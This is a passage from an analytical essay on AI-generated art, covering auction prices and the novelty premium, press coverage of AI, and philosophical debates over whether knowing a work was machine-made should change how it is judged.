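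The buyer may not have made a mistake, since some collectors pay for an object's place in history, as they might for the first print of a famous photograph. Daniele and Song suggest that in twenty years the portrait may stand as a record of what people imagined AI to be when it was made, rather than as the best AI art of its time. The novelty premium would then be a fair price for a historical document, but it would not show whether the picture is good.

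### What happened to prices after the first sale

If buyers paid for novelty, later works of the same kind should have sold for less. The table shows the best-known sales that followed. The prices include fees, but the estimates don't.

| Sale | What was new about it | Estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Edmond de Belamy* by Obvious, Christie's, October 2018 | First work credited to an algorithm at an auction house | $7,000–10,000 | $432,500 |
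| *Memories of Passersby I* by Mario Klingemann, Sotheby's, March 2019 | First auction of an AI work in Europe | £30,000–40,000 | £40,000 ($51,012) |
| *La Baronne de Belamy* by Obvious, Sotheby's, late 2019 | Nothing | $20,000–30,000 | $25,000 |
| *A.I. God. Portrait of Alan Turing* by the robot Ai-Da, Sotheby's, November 2024 | First auction of a work by a humanoid robot | From $120,000 | About $1.1 million |
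| *Augmented Intelligence*, 34 lots, Christie's, March 2025 | First sale at a major house devoted to AI art | From $600,000 or $806,100 for the whole sale | $728,784 |

Klingemann's installation *Memories of Passersby I* uses neural networks to generate an endless stream of imaginary faces on two screens. The winning bid of £32,000 was within the estimate on Sotheby's page, but Artnet News called the sale "something of an anticlimax", and Dazed ran the headline *AI artwork flops at auction, robot apocalypse not here yet* (Alemoru, 2019). Both outlets were comparing the bid with the Belamy price, not the estimate. A £32,000 work by a human artist would probably not have got its own headline, especially in a sale where a Keith Haring painting sold for about $1.24 million.

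The clearest sign of fading novelty is the resale of another portrait from the Belamy series. Laugero-Lasserre paid about $12,000 for one portrait before the Christie's auction, where another brought $432,500. About a year later, *La Baronne de Belamy* sold for $25,000, 94% less than the Christie's price. Artnet News reported in *Has the AI-Generated Art Bubble Already Burst?* that bidding lasted less than 25 seconds. The three portraits had the same makers and method, so most of the Christie's price can't reflect the quality of the series and may instead reflect being first.

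These are different pictures, though, and an auction price depends heavily on the two most eager bidders. Two rivals were enough to push the portrait to $432,500 in October 2018, so some of the fall could be a return to normal after one unusual contest. *La Baronne* also sold for about twice what Laugero-Lasserre had paid for a related portrait, which might be a lasting benefit of the publicity or simply the difference between a private sale and an auction.

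The sale of Ai-Da's portrait complicates the idea that novelty only fades. The gallerist Aidan Meller led the team that built Ai-Da, a robot with a human-looking face. Sotheby's called the sale the first auction of an artwork by a humanoid robot, according to Dege's *How AI is shaking up the art scene* (2024). HENI's *Ai-Da Robot Leads Sotheby's, Online $1.29m 'Digital Art Day Auction'* (2024) gives the price as $1.12 million, 87% of the auction's total. The seller was guaranteed an agreed minimum whatever the bids, but that alone can't explain a price about nine times the low estimate. Six years after the Belamy sale, sellers could still find a new "first", and this time photographers also had a robot to photograph.

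A "first" doesn't guarantee a high price, however. At *Augmented Intelligence*, 28 of the 34 lots found buyers, and one work by Refik Anadol, an artist known for large digital installations, brought in $277,200 of the $728,784 total. Reporters disagreed about whether the sale had gone well:

- Artdaily's *Augmented Intelligence totals $728,784 at Christie's* (2025) reports that the total surpassed the initial estimate.
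- The Art Newspaper, quoted in RightsTech's *Christie’s AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000* (2025), called the total "middling" and compared it with a low estimate of $600,000.
- HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) gives a low estimate of $806,100 and reports that the sale fell short of it.

Fees account for part of the disagreement. They added about 24% to the winning bid for the Belamy portrait. If they added the same share in 2025, the winning bids totaled about $590,000 ($728,784 ÷ 1.24), slightly below the lower of the two estimates. In that case, a headline about beating expectations depended on comparing a total with fees to an estimate without them. Nicole Sales Giles, who ran digital art sales at Christie's, told Ocula that the sale was partly a test of whether collectors would acknowledge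 digital artists' significance, and she took the results as confirming that they did. She was using price as evidence of artistic importance, the inference that worries critics of the novelty premium.

The sale also made news because of a dispute over whether the works were creative progress or mass theft, which Herrington (2025) describes in *Wonder and Outrage at AI Art Auction*. Conflict attracts journalists as reliably as novelty does, so coverage could stay high after AI art stops being new. In September 2025, the Art Newspaper reported that Christie's had closed its digital art department while the market for NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, was far below its peak, so the closure reflects more than demand for AI art.

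Counting the articles about each sale would show whether coverage has declined along with some of the prices. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) is the closest thing to a long record, with 439 passages of 500 words about AI art from 2013 to 2025. Passages about technical engineering made up half of the 2018 material and 28% of the 2020 material. But these are shares of each year's passages, so they don't show whether the amount of coverage rose or fell. The sample also includes only material from the first page of Google's results, which favours stories that were already prominent.

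Sellers can use past press coverage to promote later work. When Christie's later offered another Obvious print, *Grande Ammiraglio Navas*, its description mentioned the mainstream attention the collective had received, the $432,500 sale in 2018 and that sale's status as a "first". It contained almost nothing about the print itself.

### How journalists worded the stories

*Media Portrayal of AI-Generated Art as Possessing or Lacking Cultural Capital* (Samsonov, 2024), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, examined whether journalists presented AI art as having cultural capital. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used this term for the knowledge, objects and credentials that give people standing in a field such as art. Samsonov studied 65 articles published between October 2018 and January 2024 in 14 outlets, including the New York Times, CNN, Wired and ARTnews.

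Samsonov found that journalists framed AI art in seven recurring ways: as unethical theft, the product of a new artistic tool, something institutions were unprepared for, a threat to artists, a repeat of old disputes about photography, work lacking a human contribution, and a source of money. Supporters and opponents got roughly equal space, and no single view dominated. This suggests that newspapers don't simply promote the AI art they choose to cover.

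The press comes closest to treating attention as merit in its stories about sale prices. Samsonov quotes a New York Times report that the Belamy portrait sold for more than double the combined price of a Warhol print and a Roy Lichtenstein bronze displayed near it. Another outlet compared it with a Picasso print that sold for the same amount in the same auction. These comparisons are accurate, but they place an unknown collective beside Warhol and Picasso based on a single day's bidding.

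Samsonov's finding of balance is weaker than it sounds because it rests on close reading, with no count of favourable and unfavourable articles. The choice of cases may also have produced some of the balance. Samsonov included a copyright refusal and a lawsuit by artists alongside auctions and prize competitions, and coverage of a lawsuit naturally includes opponents.

The thesis also can't test whether novelty gets works into the news. Samsonov started from AI works that had already made headlines and used only outlets that had covered Jason Allen's prize at the Colorado State Fair, which excluded any outlet that ignored AI art altogether. Samsonov acknowledges that coverage itself may suggest to readers that a work has value, whatever the article says, and that analyzing the wording can't capture this.

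### How presentation makes a machine look creative

Galleries can influence what people infer in much the same way newspapers do. In *The Lovelace Effect*, Natale and Henrickson use that name for situations in which people perceive a computer's behaviour as original and creative. They contrast it with the "Lovelace objection", the claim that computers can't originate anything. The effect is about what people believe a machine has done, which depends partly on how somebody presents it.

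Their main example is AICAN, an image generator built by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues at Rutgers University. One network produces images and another compares them with 80,000 Western paintings from the past five centuries. The designers wanted the system to learn the look of those paintings without copying it too closely. In 2019 a gallery in Chelsea, New York's main art district, gave AICAN a solo exhibition, which Mashable called "AI's first art exhibit".

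Natale and Henrickson show how much of the impression of creativity came from people rather than software. The gallery hung the pictures individually, several in wooden frames. Titles such as *Faceless Portrait of a Merchant* followed the conventions of old portraits. The accompanying text described AICAN as a "technical artist" that "lives at the Art and AI Lab ...", and the publicity described the show as a collaboration between AICAN and its creator, Elgammal. Prints sold for between $6,000 and $18,000. Elgammal does not consider himself an artist, but he was in effect presenting his software as one.

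Elgammal observed that people were less ready to accept the images as art when he showed them at technology events. That fits the argument, but it isn't an experiment. Chelsea gallery visitors differ from people who attend technology fairs, and the gallery may have shown better images. Elgammal's team also ran a test at an art fair, asking visitors to tell AICAN's pictures from human ones. The team chose the human pictures, so visitors' difficulty might reflect that choice. A stronger test would be to hang the same AICAN prints, randomly assigned to be either framed and titled or unframed and numbered, and ask similar visitors how creative the system was.

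Obvious had used many of the same devices a year earlier. Its portrait had a gilded frame, an equation for a signature, and a place in an invented family tree. Lloyd called it "exactly the kind of artwork we have been selling for 250 years". The sellers could therefore offer it to buyers as both a familiar object and a historic break.

### Does the press hype AI in general?

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines the wording of news about AI as a whole, not AI art in particular. It covers 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Few used "hype language", such as claims of revolution or comparisons with the discovery of fire, and more described how AI had fallen short of earlier promises. About 90% focused on what AI was doing at the time instead of speculating about its future.

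The tone still leaned positive, with benefits dominating in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Tone differed much more between articles that quoted different kinds of source.

| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Both people with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
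| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake here include university researchers who built the system, as well as companies with a financial interest. If the same pattern holds for art, a story that quotes only the auction house and the artists should be much more positive than one that also quotes a rival artist or a critic. But a story's subject could determine both its sources and its tone, so quoting people with a stake may not be what makes it positive. A reporter covering a product launch will speak to its makers, while one investigating a biased algorithm will look for its victims.

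Vicsek and colleagues also studied an unusually quiet year. Coverage had peaked in 2019 and fell before surging after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen read AI coverage published between June 2020 and September 2023, before and after that release, in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more tension and uncertainty, such as comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, than promotion. But the newspapers tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.

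Rasmus Nielsen, writing as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry tends to lead the coverage and that reporters often take its claims at face value. A 2018 study of British news found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI.

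These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different steps. The British figure is about why a story gets written, and the American one is about the language in it. If a company's press release determines which AI system readers hear about, a reporter can describe that system in measured language and still be covering an announcement that didn't deserve an article. The Belamy portrait is a good example, because Christie's created the event and even hostile critics then wrote about it.

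### The works that nobody reports

Journalists writing about a striking AI picture seldom mention how many dull ones its makers threw away. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the picture is typical of the system or a rare success. The art collective Obvious tried nudes and landscapes before settling on portraits, according to Christie's, and published eleven images from the Belamy series. The robot Ai-Da painted 15 pictures of parts of Alan Turing's face, and only three went into the finished portrait, according to Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint*.

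Choosing the best of ten pictures already improves results a good deal, and image generators let people choose from far more. On the same bell-curve assumption, the best of 1,000 pictures will be about 3.2 standard deviations above a system's average. Suppose a human painter's typical canvas is two standard deviations above that average. If a newspaper prints the best of the system's 1,000 pictures beside that canvas, the system will look like the better painter. Readers may then give the machine credit that belongs to the person who chose the picture.

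Human artists discard work too, and museums show only a fraction of what they own. But a painter who makes forty canvases a year can't choose the best of 1,000, while someone with an image generator can do it in an afternoon. Klingemann's installation is an exception. He trained it to his taste by accepting or rejecting images, but it generates new faces while the viewer watches, so nobody picks out the good ones first.

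A second missing number, the count of works that newspapers ignored, matters more for the claim that the press favours AI work. Suppose a city has 1,000 exhibitions by human artists in a year and 20 of AI art, and the local paper reviews 50 of the first group and 4 of the second. Human artists get more than twelve times as many reviews, but an AI exhibition has a 20% chance of a review and a human one only 5%. Anyone who counted only the reviews would wrongly conclude that the paper favours human artists. Samsonov and the researchers who studied AI news all began with published articles, so their data can't provide these rates.

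Even the rates wouldn't prove that novelty explains the gap, because the AI exhibitions might have been better, in more famous galleries, or backed by larger publicity budgets.

### Sending one picture to editors under two makers

An experimenter could test whether editors' choices depend on who is said to have made a picture by sending several hundred of them the same picture and press release. A randomly chosen half would read that a painter made the picture, and the other half that an AI system did. Since everything else would be identical, a reliable difference in how many editors ran the story would come from the stated maker.

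Such a test would need many outlets, because editors turn down most press releases. If they took up 5% of the human stories and 10% of the AI ones, the test would need about 435 outlets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many small local papers would be easier to recruit than a few national ones, but they might care less about being first with a story.

To separate novelty from quality, an experiment should send editors several pictures that blind judges have already rated from weak to strong, and vary whether the editors are told that AI made them. If editors cover a weak picture more often when they think AI made it, they are responding to who made it rather than how good it is. If the AI label helps only the strong pictures, editors may find good work more surprising from a machine than from a person. The label could also reduce coverage, since an editor who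 has received hundreds of AI pictures might delete another one without looking at it. An experiment run in 2018 could therefore easily give the opposite result to one run today.

Lying to journalists raises an ethical problem because an editor might publish the lie. Bob Sturm and Oded Ben-Tal accepted that risk with their album of computer-composed Irish tunes. An experimenter could avoid lying by choosing a work that supports both descriptions, such as a picture that an artist made with a generator over several weeks. One accurate press release would lead with the artist, and another would lead with the program. This would test the effect of emphasis rather than of the maker, but Christie's also chose what to emphasize when it sold the Belamy portrait as the work of an algorithm.

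Testing whether readers take press coverage as a sign of quality would require a separate experiment. Researchers could show participants the same AI-made picture, tell a random half that a national newspaper had written about it, and ask them all how good it is. To find out whether press attention helps AI work more than human work, they would repeat the comparison with the picture credited to a person, and they would need a much larger sample.

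## Is it a mistake to judge a work by who made it?

People can reasonably think less of a work as an achievement when they learn that a program made it, but a lower score for its colours or rhythm is much harder to defend, because those are the same whoever made it. Philosophers worked out most of the arguments on both sides long before generative AI, usually by asking what is wrong with a forged painting.

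### The case for ignoring the maker

In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which the critic Abraham Bredius called "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics had ignored, had painted it. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979), he had planned to reveal the forgery and embarrass the critics, but the picture earned so much that he went on forging. He confessed only after the war, when he stood trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

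In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), Alfred Lessing argued that the forger's confession didn't change the painting's aesthetic merit, because it didn't change the paint. The writer Arthur Koestler made a similar argument about collectors. He thought that someone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but has no interest in a reproduction they can't tell from it, is at best confused and at worst a snob.

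The same argument applies to AI labels. If a work's aesthetic value depends only on what people can see, hear or read in it, and a new label changes none of that, then any change in its rating is a mistake.

Lessing did think something was wrong with forgery, namely its lack of originality. Vermeer worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren imitated it almost three hundred years later. For Lessing, this counts against van Meegeren's place in the history of art, but not against the beauty of the painting.

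In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the literary critic Roland Barthes objected to critics who explained a text by its writer's life and feelings. He saw a text as a weave of quotations from the surrounding culture, and thought its meaning came together in the reader. A reader who marks down a poem about grief because nobody felt that grief is using the author's life in just the way he opposed. But Barthes was writing about how to interpret texts, and his essay doesn't show that two identical texts are equally good.

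A thought experiment on A Philosopher's Blog makes caring about the maker look silly. A person and a robot produce identical paintings. A judge is told that the person made painting A and says that only A is art. Then the judge is told that the robot actually made A, and has to reverse the verdict.

Reversals like this can be reasonable. Suppose two runners finish a marathon in the same time, and an official hears first that one of them took a bus, and then that it was the other one. The official should change the result each time, even though the finish-line photograph stays the same, because the result depends on how they got there. Whether the art judge is being foolish depends on whether judging art means judging only the finished work or also how it was made.

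### Art as achievement

Dutton thinks judging a work is partly like judging a race. He imagines Smith, who is thrilled by a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*, a set of very difficult piano pieces. Then a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the recording. Smith is disappointed, and Dutton thinks he is right to be, because success in playing Liszt depends partly on producing the notes with ten fingers.

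Dutton considers every work of art a performance, because somebody solved problems to make it. Schubert's song "Erlkönig" sets a Goethe poem with three voices, and listeners admire how he handled them as well as how the song sounds. Dutton contrasts this with an example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which people learn that an object they took for a primitive carving is an accident of nature. They can still call it "angular" or "jagged", but not "witty" or "economical", because those words credit a maker.

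Dutton calls it philistine either to reject a picture outright on hearing that it is forged or to insist that the news makes no difference. Smith may come to admire the engineers' skill once he knows that is what he is hearing. The maker's name alone doesn't matter much. Dutton thinks that if scholars found that Shelley had written some decent stanzas credited to Keats, nobody would need to reassess them much, because the achievement would be similar.

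Commenting on a draft of Dutton's essay, the philosopher Kendall Walton gave the example of a believer who sees the Grand Canyon as God's work. Making it would hardly be an achievement for a being that powerful, so the result is "too easy to be impressive". Many readers now react to fluent verse from a chatbot in the same way.

Noël Carroll, whose distinction between success value and reception value came up in the discussion of newspaper critics, reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that a perfect forgery gives people the same experience as the original but is worth less because it isn't original. He concludes that a work's value must lie partly in what the artist accomplished, not only in the experience it gives.

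Goldman (2009), reviewing Carroll's *On Criticism*, doubts that people experience a work the same way after learning about its history. Learning how the first movement of Beethoven's Third Symphony changed the classical style will change how someone hears it, and learning that a picture is forged will change how someone sees it. This disagreement affects how to interpret the label experiments. If Carroll is right, a reader who learns that AI wrote a poem may enjoy it just as much but value it less. If Goldman is right, the reader may also be justified in enjoying it less.

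Goldman also holds that a work's unintended merits can count. Critics could praise Beethoven's work for transforming the symphony even if he had not planned to. By the same reasoning, a good line in an AI-generated poem could be a merit of the poem even though no one intended it.

### Walton's categories

Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) is the most influential argument that a work's history affects even how it looks. He divides a work's features according to the category in which people see it. For paintings, flatness is standard, since nearly all paintings are flat and viewers ignore their flatness. Colours and shapes are variable, and they make a painting expressive. An object sticking out of the canvas would be contra-standard, because it would tend to disqualify the work as a painting.

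Walton then imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that bulge and jut in different ways. These people would see Picasso's painting as a strikingly flat guernica. Walton thinks they would find it "cold, stark, lifeless", or perhaps restful, whereas we find it violent and dynamic. Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints the passage.

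If every category were as good as any other, nobody could be wrong about *Guernica*. Walton rejects this and offers four considerations that help to decide which category is correct, as Savčić (2025), in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, sets out:

- The work has many features that are standard for the category.
- The work comes off better in that category than in others.
- The artist meant people to see it that way.
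- The artist's society recognised the category.

The last two depend on history, so two objects that look identical could belong in different categories, and one could be dynamic while the other is lifeless.

Critics have attacked both halves of the argument. Daniel Nathan accepted that categories matter but thought that a work's own features usually settle which one applies. Walton replied that, judged by its features alone, a work fits countless absurd categories, such as pieces whose first, seventeenth and twenty-first harmonic intervals are major seconds. Nick Zangwill suggested that changing the category changes only the comparison, not how lively the work actually is. *Guernica* is lively for a painting and lifeless for a guernica, just as a person can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

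Zangwill's point is useful even to people who side with Walton, because a seven-point scale seldom specifies what to compare the work with. Two readers who agree entirely about a generated poem may rate it differently, one giving it 5 because it is good for a computer and the other giving it 3 because it falls short of Keats.

### Does art need a maker with intentions?

Dutton and Walton assumed that somebody made the work. Several philosophers now argue that an AI system can't be a creative maker, because creativity requires acting on purpose. In Berys Gaut's best-known example, a person knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. Gaut says the person was lucky, not creative. Others add that calling someone creative is praise, and that praise makes sense only for those responsible for what they did.

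Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, argue that philosophers should drop this requirement and look instead for a stable ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. Intentions are good evidence of that ability in people, which explains the spilt paint example, but they aren't the only evidence. A system can also show it by repeatedly producing good and varied images on request, which luck wouldn't explain.

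They also point out that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news since about 2017, which suggests that the old intuition is fading. This is weak support because, as they concede, some of these uses may deny that AI is creative. The phrase also often just means AI for creative work, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine.

Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, argues that creativity requires only a minimal kind of agency. On this view, the reasons for requiring agency are met by a system that pursues goals, even if it lacks the beliefs and desires that many philosophers think machines can't have. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that following rules can be creative only when an agent does it, and that the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency without producing agency. The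 two disagree about whether pursuing a goal is itself a simple kind of agency or only an imitation of one.

Even if Thomson-Jones is right, it doesn't follow that AI-made work deserves lower ratings. In Gaut's example, the painting on the floor is beautiful and original. The clumsy visitor doesn't count as creative because it was an accident, but the painting is no less beautiful for that. An argument about agency can therefore justify a low rating for the maker's creativity without affecting the rating for the work's beauty. IAI's *There's no such thing as AI art* grants that the maker may not matter when people look at a picture only for its beauty, but argues that art also connects them with somebody who had something at stake.

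Savčić goes further and uses Walton's theory to argue that some AI images have no correct category, such as those made by AICAN, the image generator from the Chelsea exhibition. AICAN has no intentions, and no society recognised the new styles that its designers pushed it towards, so Walton's two historical considerations do not determine a category. Savčić concludes that its images are like clouds or mountains, in that one person may find them serene and another menacing without either being wrong.

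If so, viewers make no mistake when they mark an AICAN print down or when they prefer it to a Rothko. But the argument covers only images that no artist has altered, and even there the gallery's frames and titles gave viewers a fair idea of how to look at the prints. Many people now also recognise AI images as a distinct kind of picture, so Walton's fourth consideration may now apply to them.

Most AI-made work also has a person behind it, so one can ask Dutton's question about that person. Cross does this in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* and finds two kinds of achievement. Some artists use a generator to make a good picture, and the picture is their achievement. Others explore how the generator represents the world, and their images are evidence of what they found. For example, in *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo had an image generator depict endangered and extinct species,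 and the results look very little like the animals.

Without an AI label, a viewer might take Crespo's images for poor drawings of animals. The images are a record of what a system trained on millions of online pictures failed to learn about those species. Here the label should raise the rating, because it lets viewers know what the artist was doing.

### The same sonnet, written and generated

Suppose a woman spends a month writing a sonnet about clearing out her late father's house. A man asks a chatbot for a sonnet on the same subject and gets an identical poem in one second. This would never happen in practice, but the example keeps the text fixed, as do experiments that change only the label saying who made a work.

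On Lessing's view, the two sonnets are equally good because they have the same rhymes, the same turn in the ninth line and the same last image of a kettle left on the stove. Barthes would add that the kettle means whatever the language and the reader make it mean. A reader who is moved by the woman's version but not by the man's has let a fact outside the poem spoil it.

On Dutton's view, the woman solved problems that the man never faced. She had to find a rhyme that didn't sound forced, and she cut a better line because it made her father seem a saint, while the man thought of a subject and accepted the first answer. The time she took doesn't affect how much credit she deserves, because she would have solved the same problems if she had written the poem in an afternoon instead of a month.

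The generated sonnet still involves an achievement, but it belongs mainly to the people who built the model. In 1965, a program that could write this poem would have astonished people, and newspapers would have been right to report it even if the poem was mediocre. Today the same output is routine, so the achievement view can justify some of the novelty premium for early AI work and some of the penalty for later work.

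Walton's theory distinguishes between the two sonnets less than one might expect. Both are plainly sonnets, the woman meant to write one, the man asked for one, and readers have recognised the form for centuries. All four of Walton's considerations favour treating both poems as sonnets, so readers should hear the rhymes and the turn the same way in each.

The remaining dispute is over meaning. In the woman's sonnet, the kettle may be a real kettle, and she is telling readers about something she went through. The generated poem describes nothing that happened to anyone. That is a reason to rate it lower as testimony, but a weaker reason to rate it lower as a poem, because readers don't usually check whether a poet's father has died. The thesis *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* argues that a generated text has a curator who discovers it rather than an author, and that it can still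 have literary meaning if readers interpret it as the work of an imagined author.

### Which label effects are justified?

These arguments suggest sorting label effects by the question that people answered. The table applies this to the two sonnets.

| What the reader rates | Does a lower score for the generated sonnet make sense? |
|---|---|
| The poet's skill or achievement | Yes, because the man did much less |
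| Sincerity, or what the poem tells us about a life | Yes, if the reader takes the poem as testimony |
| Enjoyment | Nobody can be wrong about how much they enjoyed a poem, but the label may be the cause |
| How well the rhythm suits the subject | Only if the label puts the poem in a different category, and correctly |
| Whether the metre is regular, or the rhymes exact | No, because these are the same in both |

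The last two rows depend on a distinction that Walton took from the philosopher Frank Sibley. Colours, shapes and sounds are non-aesthetic properties, and they give rise to aesthetic properties such as serenity, vitality and elegance. In Walton's example, the change of category turns *Guernica* from dynamic to lifeless, but it doesn't make the greys darker. His theory may therefore excuse a viewer who finds an AI-labelled picture less vivid, but not one who thinks it is physically dimmer.

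Some label effects are mistakes by this standard. Viewers in Giombini and colleagues' study compared a pianist with a self-playing piano and reported differences in tempo and rhythm, although the recordings were identical. That is a mistake under any theory of art. It is less clear whether the small penalty De Rooij found for sensory qualities in visual art is also a mistake, because a rating of how bright a picture is concerns a non-aesthetic property, while a rating of how beautiful its colours are concerns an aesthetic one.

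An overall quality rating is harder to classify because it may mix several of these questions. Suppose a quarter of a reader's overall rating reflects the writer's achievement and the rest reflects the text. If the AI label lowers the achievement score by 1.3 points and changes nothing else, the overall rating falls by 0.25 × 1.3 ≈ 0.33 points. That would account for the entire usual penalty for short texts, even though the reader has not misjudged the text.

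Raj and colleagues came close to testing this possibility when they compared judgments of artistry with judgments of objective quality. The readers who judged only quality and coherence had little reason to count the writer's achievement, so the penalty they gave should have nearly vanished, but it didn't. If the 3,590 readers fell into four equal groups and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the test could measure the difference between the two penalties to within about 0.17 points. It could have missed a small reduction, but not the disappearance of a 0.33-point penalty. Coherence is a property of the text, so at least some of the penalty looks unjustified.

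### Can knowledge improve what people perceive?

Defenders of label effects can answer that what we know has always affected what we see. The art historian Bernard Berenson wrote that once someone pronounces a picture a forgery, "we actually see the object as less and less beautiful" (quoted in The Art Newspaper, 2006). Savčić describes a more positive example from the philosopher Dustin Stokes. To a newcomer, Mondrian's *Composition A* may look sparse and cold. Someone who knows Mondrian's other compositions notices how the coloured rectangles dominate, and may find it vivid and dense. The expert sees the picture better because of what they know, and perhaps a reader who knows that a program wrote a sonnet also reads it better.

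Walton's categories show how that could work. Among poems by people, perfectly regular metre is variable, since many poets can't manage it, so it may strike a reader as accomplished. Among poems by chatbots, it is close to standard, as flatness is for paintings. A reader who knows that a poem is by a chatbot may stop noticing the regular metre, or may find it bland. They would be hearing the same poem in a different and perhaps more suitable category.

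This is the best defence of a lower score for something like rhythm, but the evidence doesn't fit it well. A change of category should make some qualities seem stronger and others weaker. Picasso's painting loses its violence among the guernicas, but it might gain serenity. In Raj and colleagues' comparison of prose and verse, the AI label lowered 17 of 18 average ratings. A general dislike of the label explains such a uniform drop more simply than a new way of reading does. Music is a partial exception, since the students in Singapore reported more awe and interest for songs they believed were by AI.

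Judging a work by its category also requires getting the category right. In a study by Raj and colleagues, readers penalised prize-winning human stories as heavily as ChatGPT's texts when they were labelled as AI-made. The readers couldn't have known that the label was false, so they weren't at fault, but believing that a chatbot wrote a human story doesn't help anyone judge it. People who decide for themselves that a work is AI-made have less excuse. McNeilly's *A Rorschach Test On AI Art* describes commenters who criticised a Monet that they took for an AI picture. McNeilly thinks it's legitimate to care who painted it, and blames the commenters only for not finding out first.

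Walton gives "made by AI" a smaller role than this defence needs. His original theory uses only categories that people can perceive in the work, so "in the style of Cézanne" qualifies but "painted by Cézanne" does not. Similarly, "in the usual chatbot style" could be a category, but "generated by a chatbot" could not. A sonnet with none of the chatbot habits wouldn't belong in the chatbot-style category, whatever its origin. Half a century later, in *Aesthetic Properties* (2020), Walton says that people hardly ever see a picture as "a thing forged". Forgery matters because it can affect which other categories are correct.

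He also thinks that people often judge works correctly without knowing any of their history. They notice a painting's serenity much as they notice a mountain goat, and they check the background only if they have reason for doubt. So his view doesn't support the idea that readers must know who wrote a poem to judge it properly.

Knowledge can also help by telling people where to look. Walton says that if he thinks a sandhill crane is over there, he turns his head and sees it. An AI label may instead lead people to look less closely. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, students reported paying less attention to emotion in paintings labelled as AI-made. Someone who skims a sonnet because a program wrote it may miss what is there, like a walker who doesn't look up after hearing that the marsh has no cranes.

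### Consent and jobs

Moral objections about training data or lost jobs can be good reasons to refuse to buy an AI-written book, whatever its quality, but they aren't evidence that its prose is clumsy.

Philosophers usually separate what makes a work good as art from its other merits and faults. *The Value of Art*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a sculpture that makes a good doorstop but isn't a better sculpture for it. Some philosophers do count moral faults as artistic ones when the work itself expresses them, as when a novel invites readers to enjoy cruelty. Training an AI on people's work without paying them is a fault in how the AI's poems are made, but a gentle poem about a kettle doesn't express that fault.

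Deception is a separate complaint. Someone who passes off a generated sonnet as a month's work misrepresents the achievement, as van Meegeren did with his forged Vermeers. But an accurate AI label removes the deception, so this complaint can't justify a lower rating from readers who were told at the start that the work was AI-made.

The jobs experiment showed how badly a protest and a judgment of quality can mix in one rating. Three experiments described in Scientific American, each with 100 people, used the better method of asking about protest and quality separately. Participants rated how much they appreciated AI-made images, and separately how acceptable it was to make them with AI, to earn money or prestige from them, and to present them as conventional art.

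A moral objection to a work and an artistic one can rest on the same fact. If a generated picture closely copies a living illustrator's style, the illustrator can object that nobody asked permission, and a critic can object that the picture isn't original. Paying the illustrator would answer the first objection but not the second.

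## How should claims about machine creativity be tested?

The usual definition of machine creativity depends on observers' judgement. Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, define their field as the study of systems that take on particular responsibilities and "exhibit behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The requirement to take on responsibilities excludes tools such as Photoshop, whose users make the creative decisions. A program meets it by making some of those decisions itself, for instance by inventing a new way to make pictures or by judging which of its own results are good.

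Colton and Wiggins specified unbiased observers because they thought people tend to credit programmers and users instead of the software, and let a belief that machines can't be creative affect their judgement. A footnote mentions anecdotal evidence of the opposite: people seemed to admire the board games of a program called Ludi more because a computer had designed them. So by 2012, researchers had noticed something like both an AI penalty and a novelty premium.

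### The search for unbiased observers

Unbiased observers are hard to find. People who see an AI label tend to mark the work down, and people who see no label may guess who made it. Excluding everyone with strong views might remove a large part of the public. When Stammer and colleagues invited comments on AI music, many answers were about AI and didn't mention the songs. One listener wrote that they "don't like anything to do with AI-generated music". Excluding such people would bias the panel towards those who like AI.

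Colton, Cook and colleagues argue in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* (2014) that hiding the maker doesn't make observers neutral. They say that people who know nothing about an artist invent a flattering story, such as a painter in a Paris garret who sells canvases for meals. Most people know too little about programming to invent a comparable story for software. Colton and colleagues therefore suspect that blind comparisons can make matters worse, by showing people how much they value a human connection. They present no experiment to support this argument.

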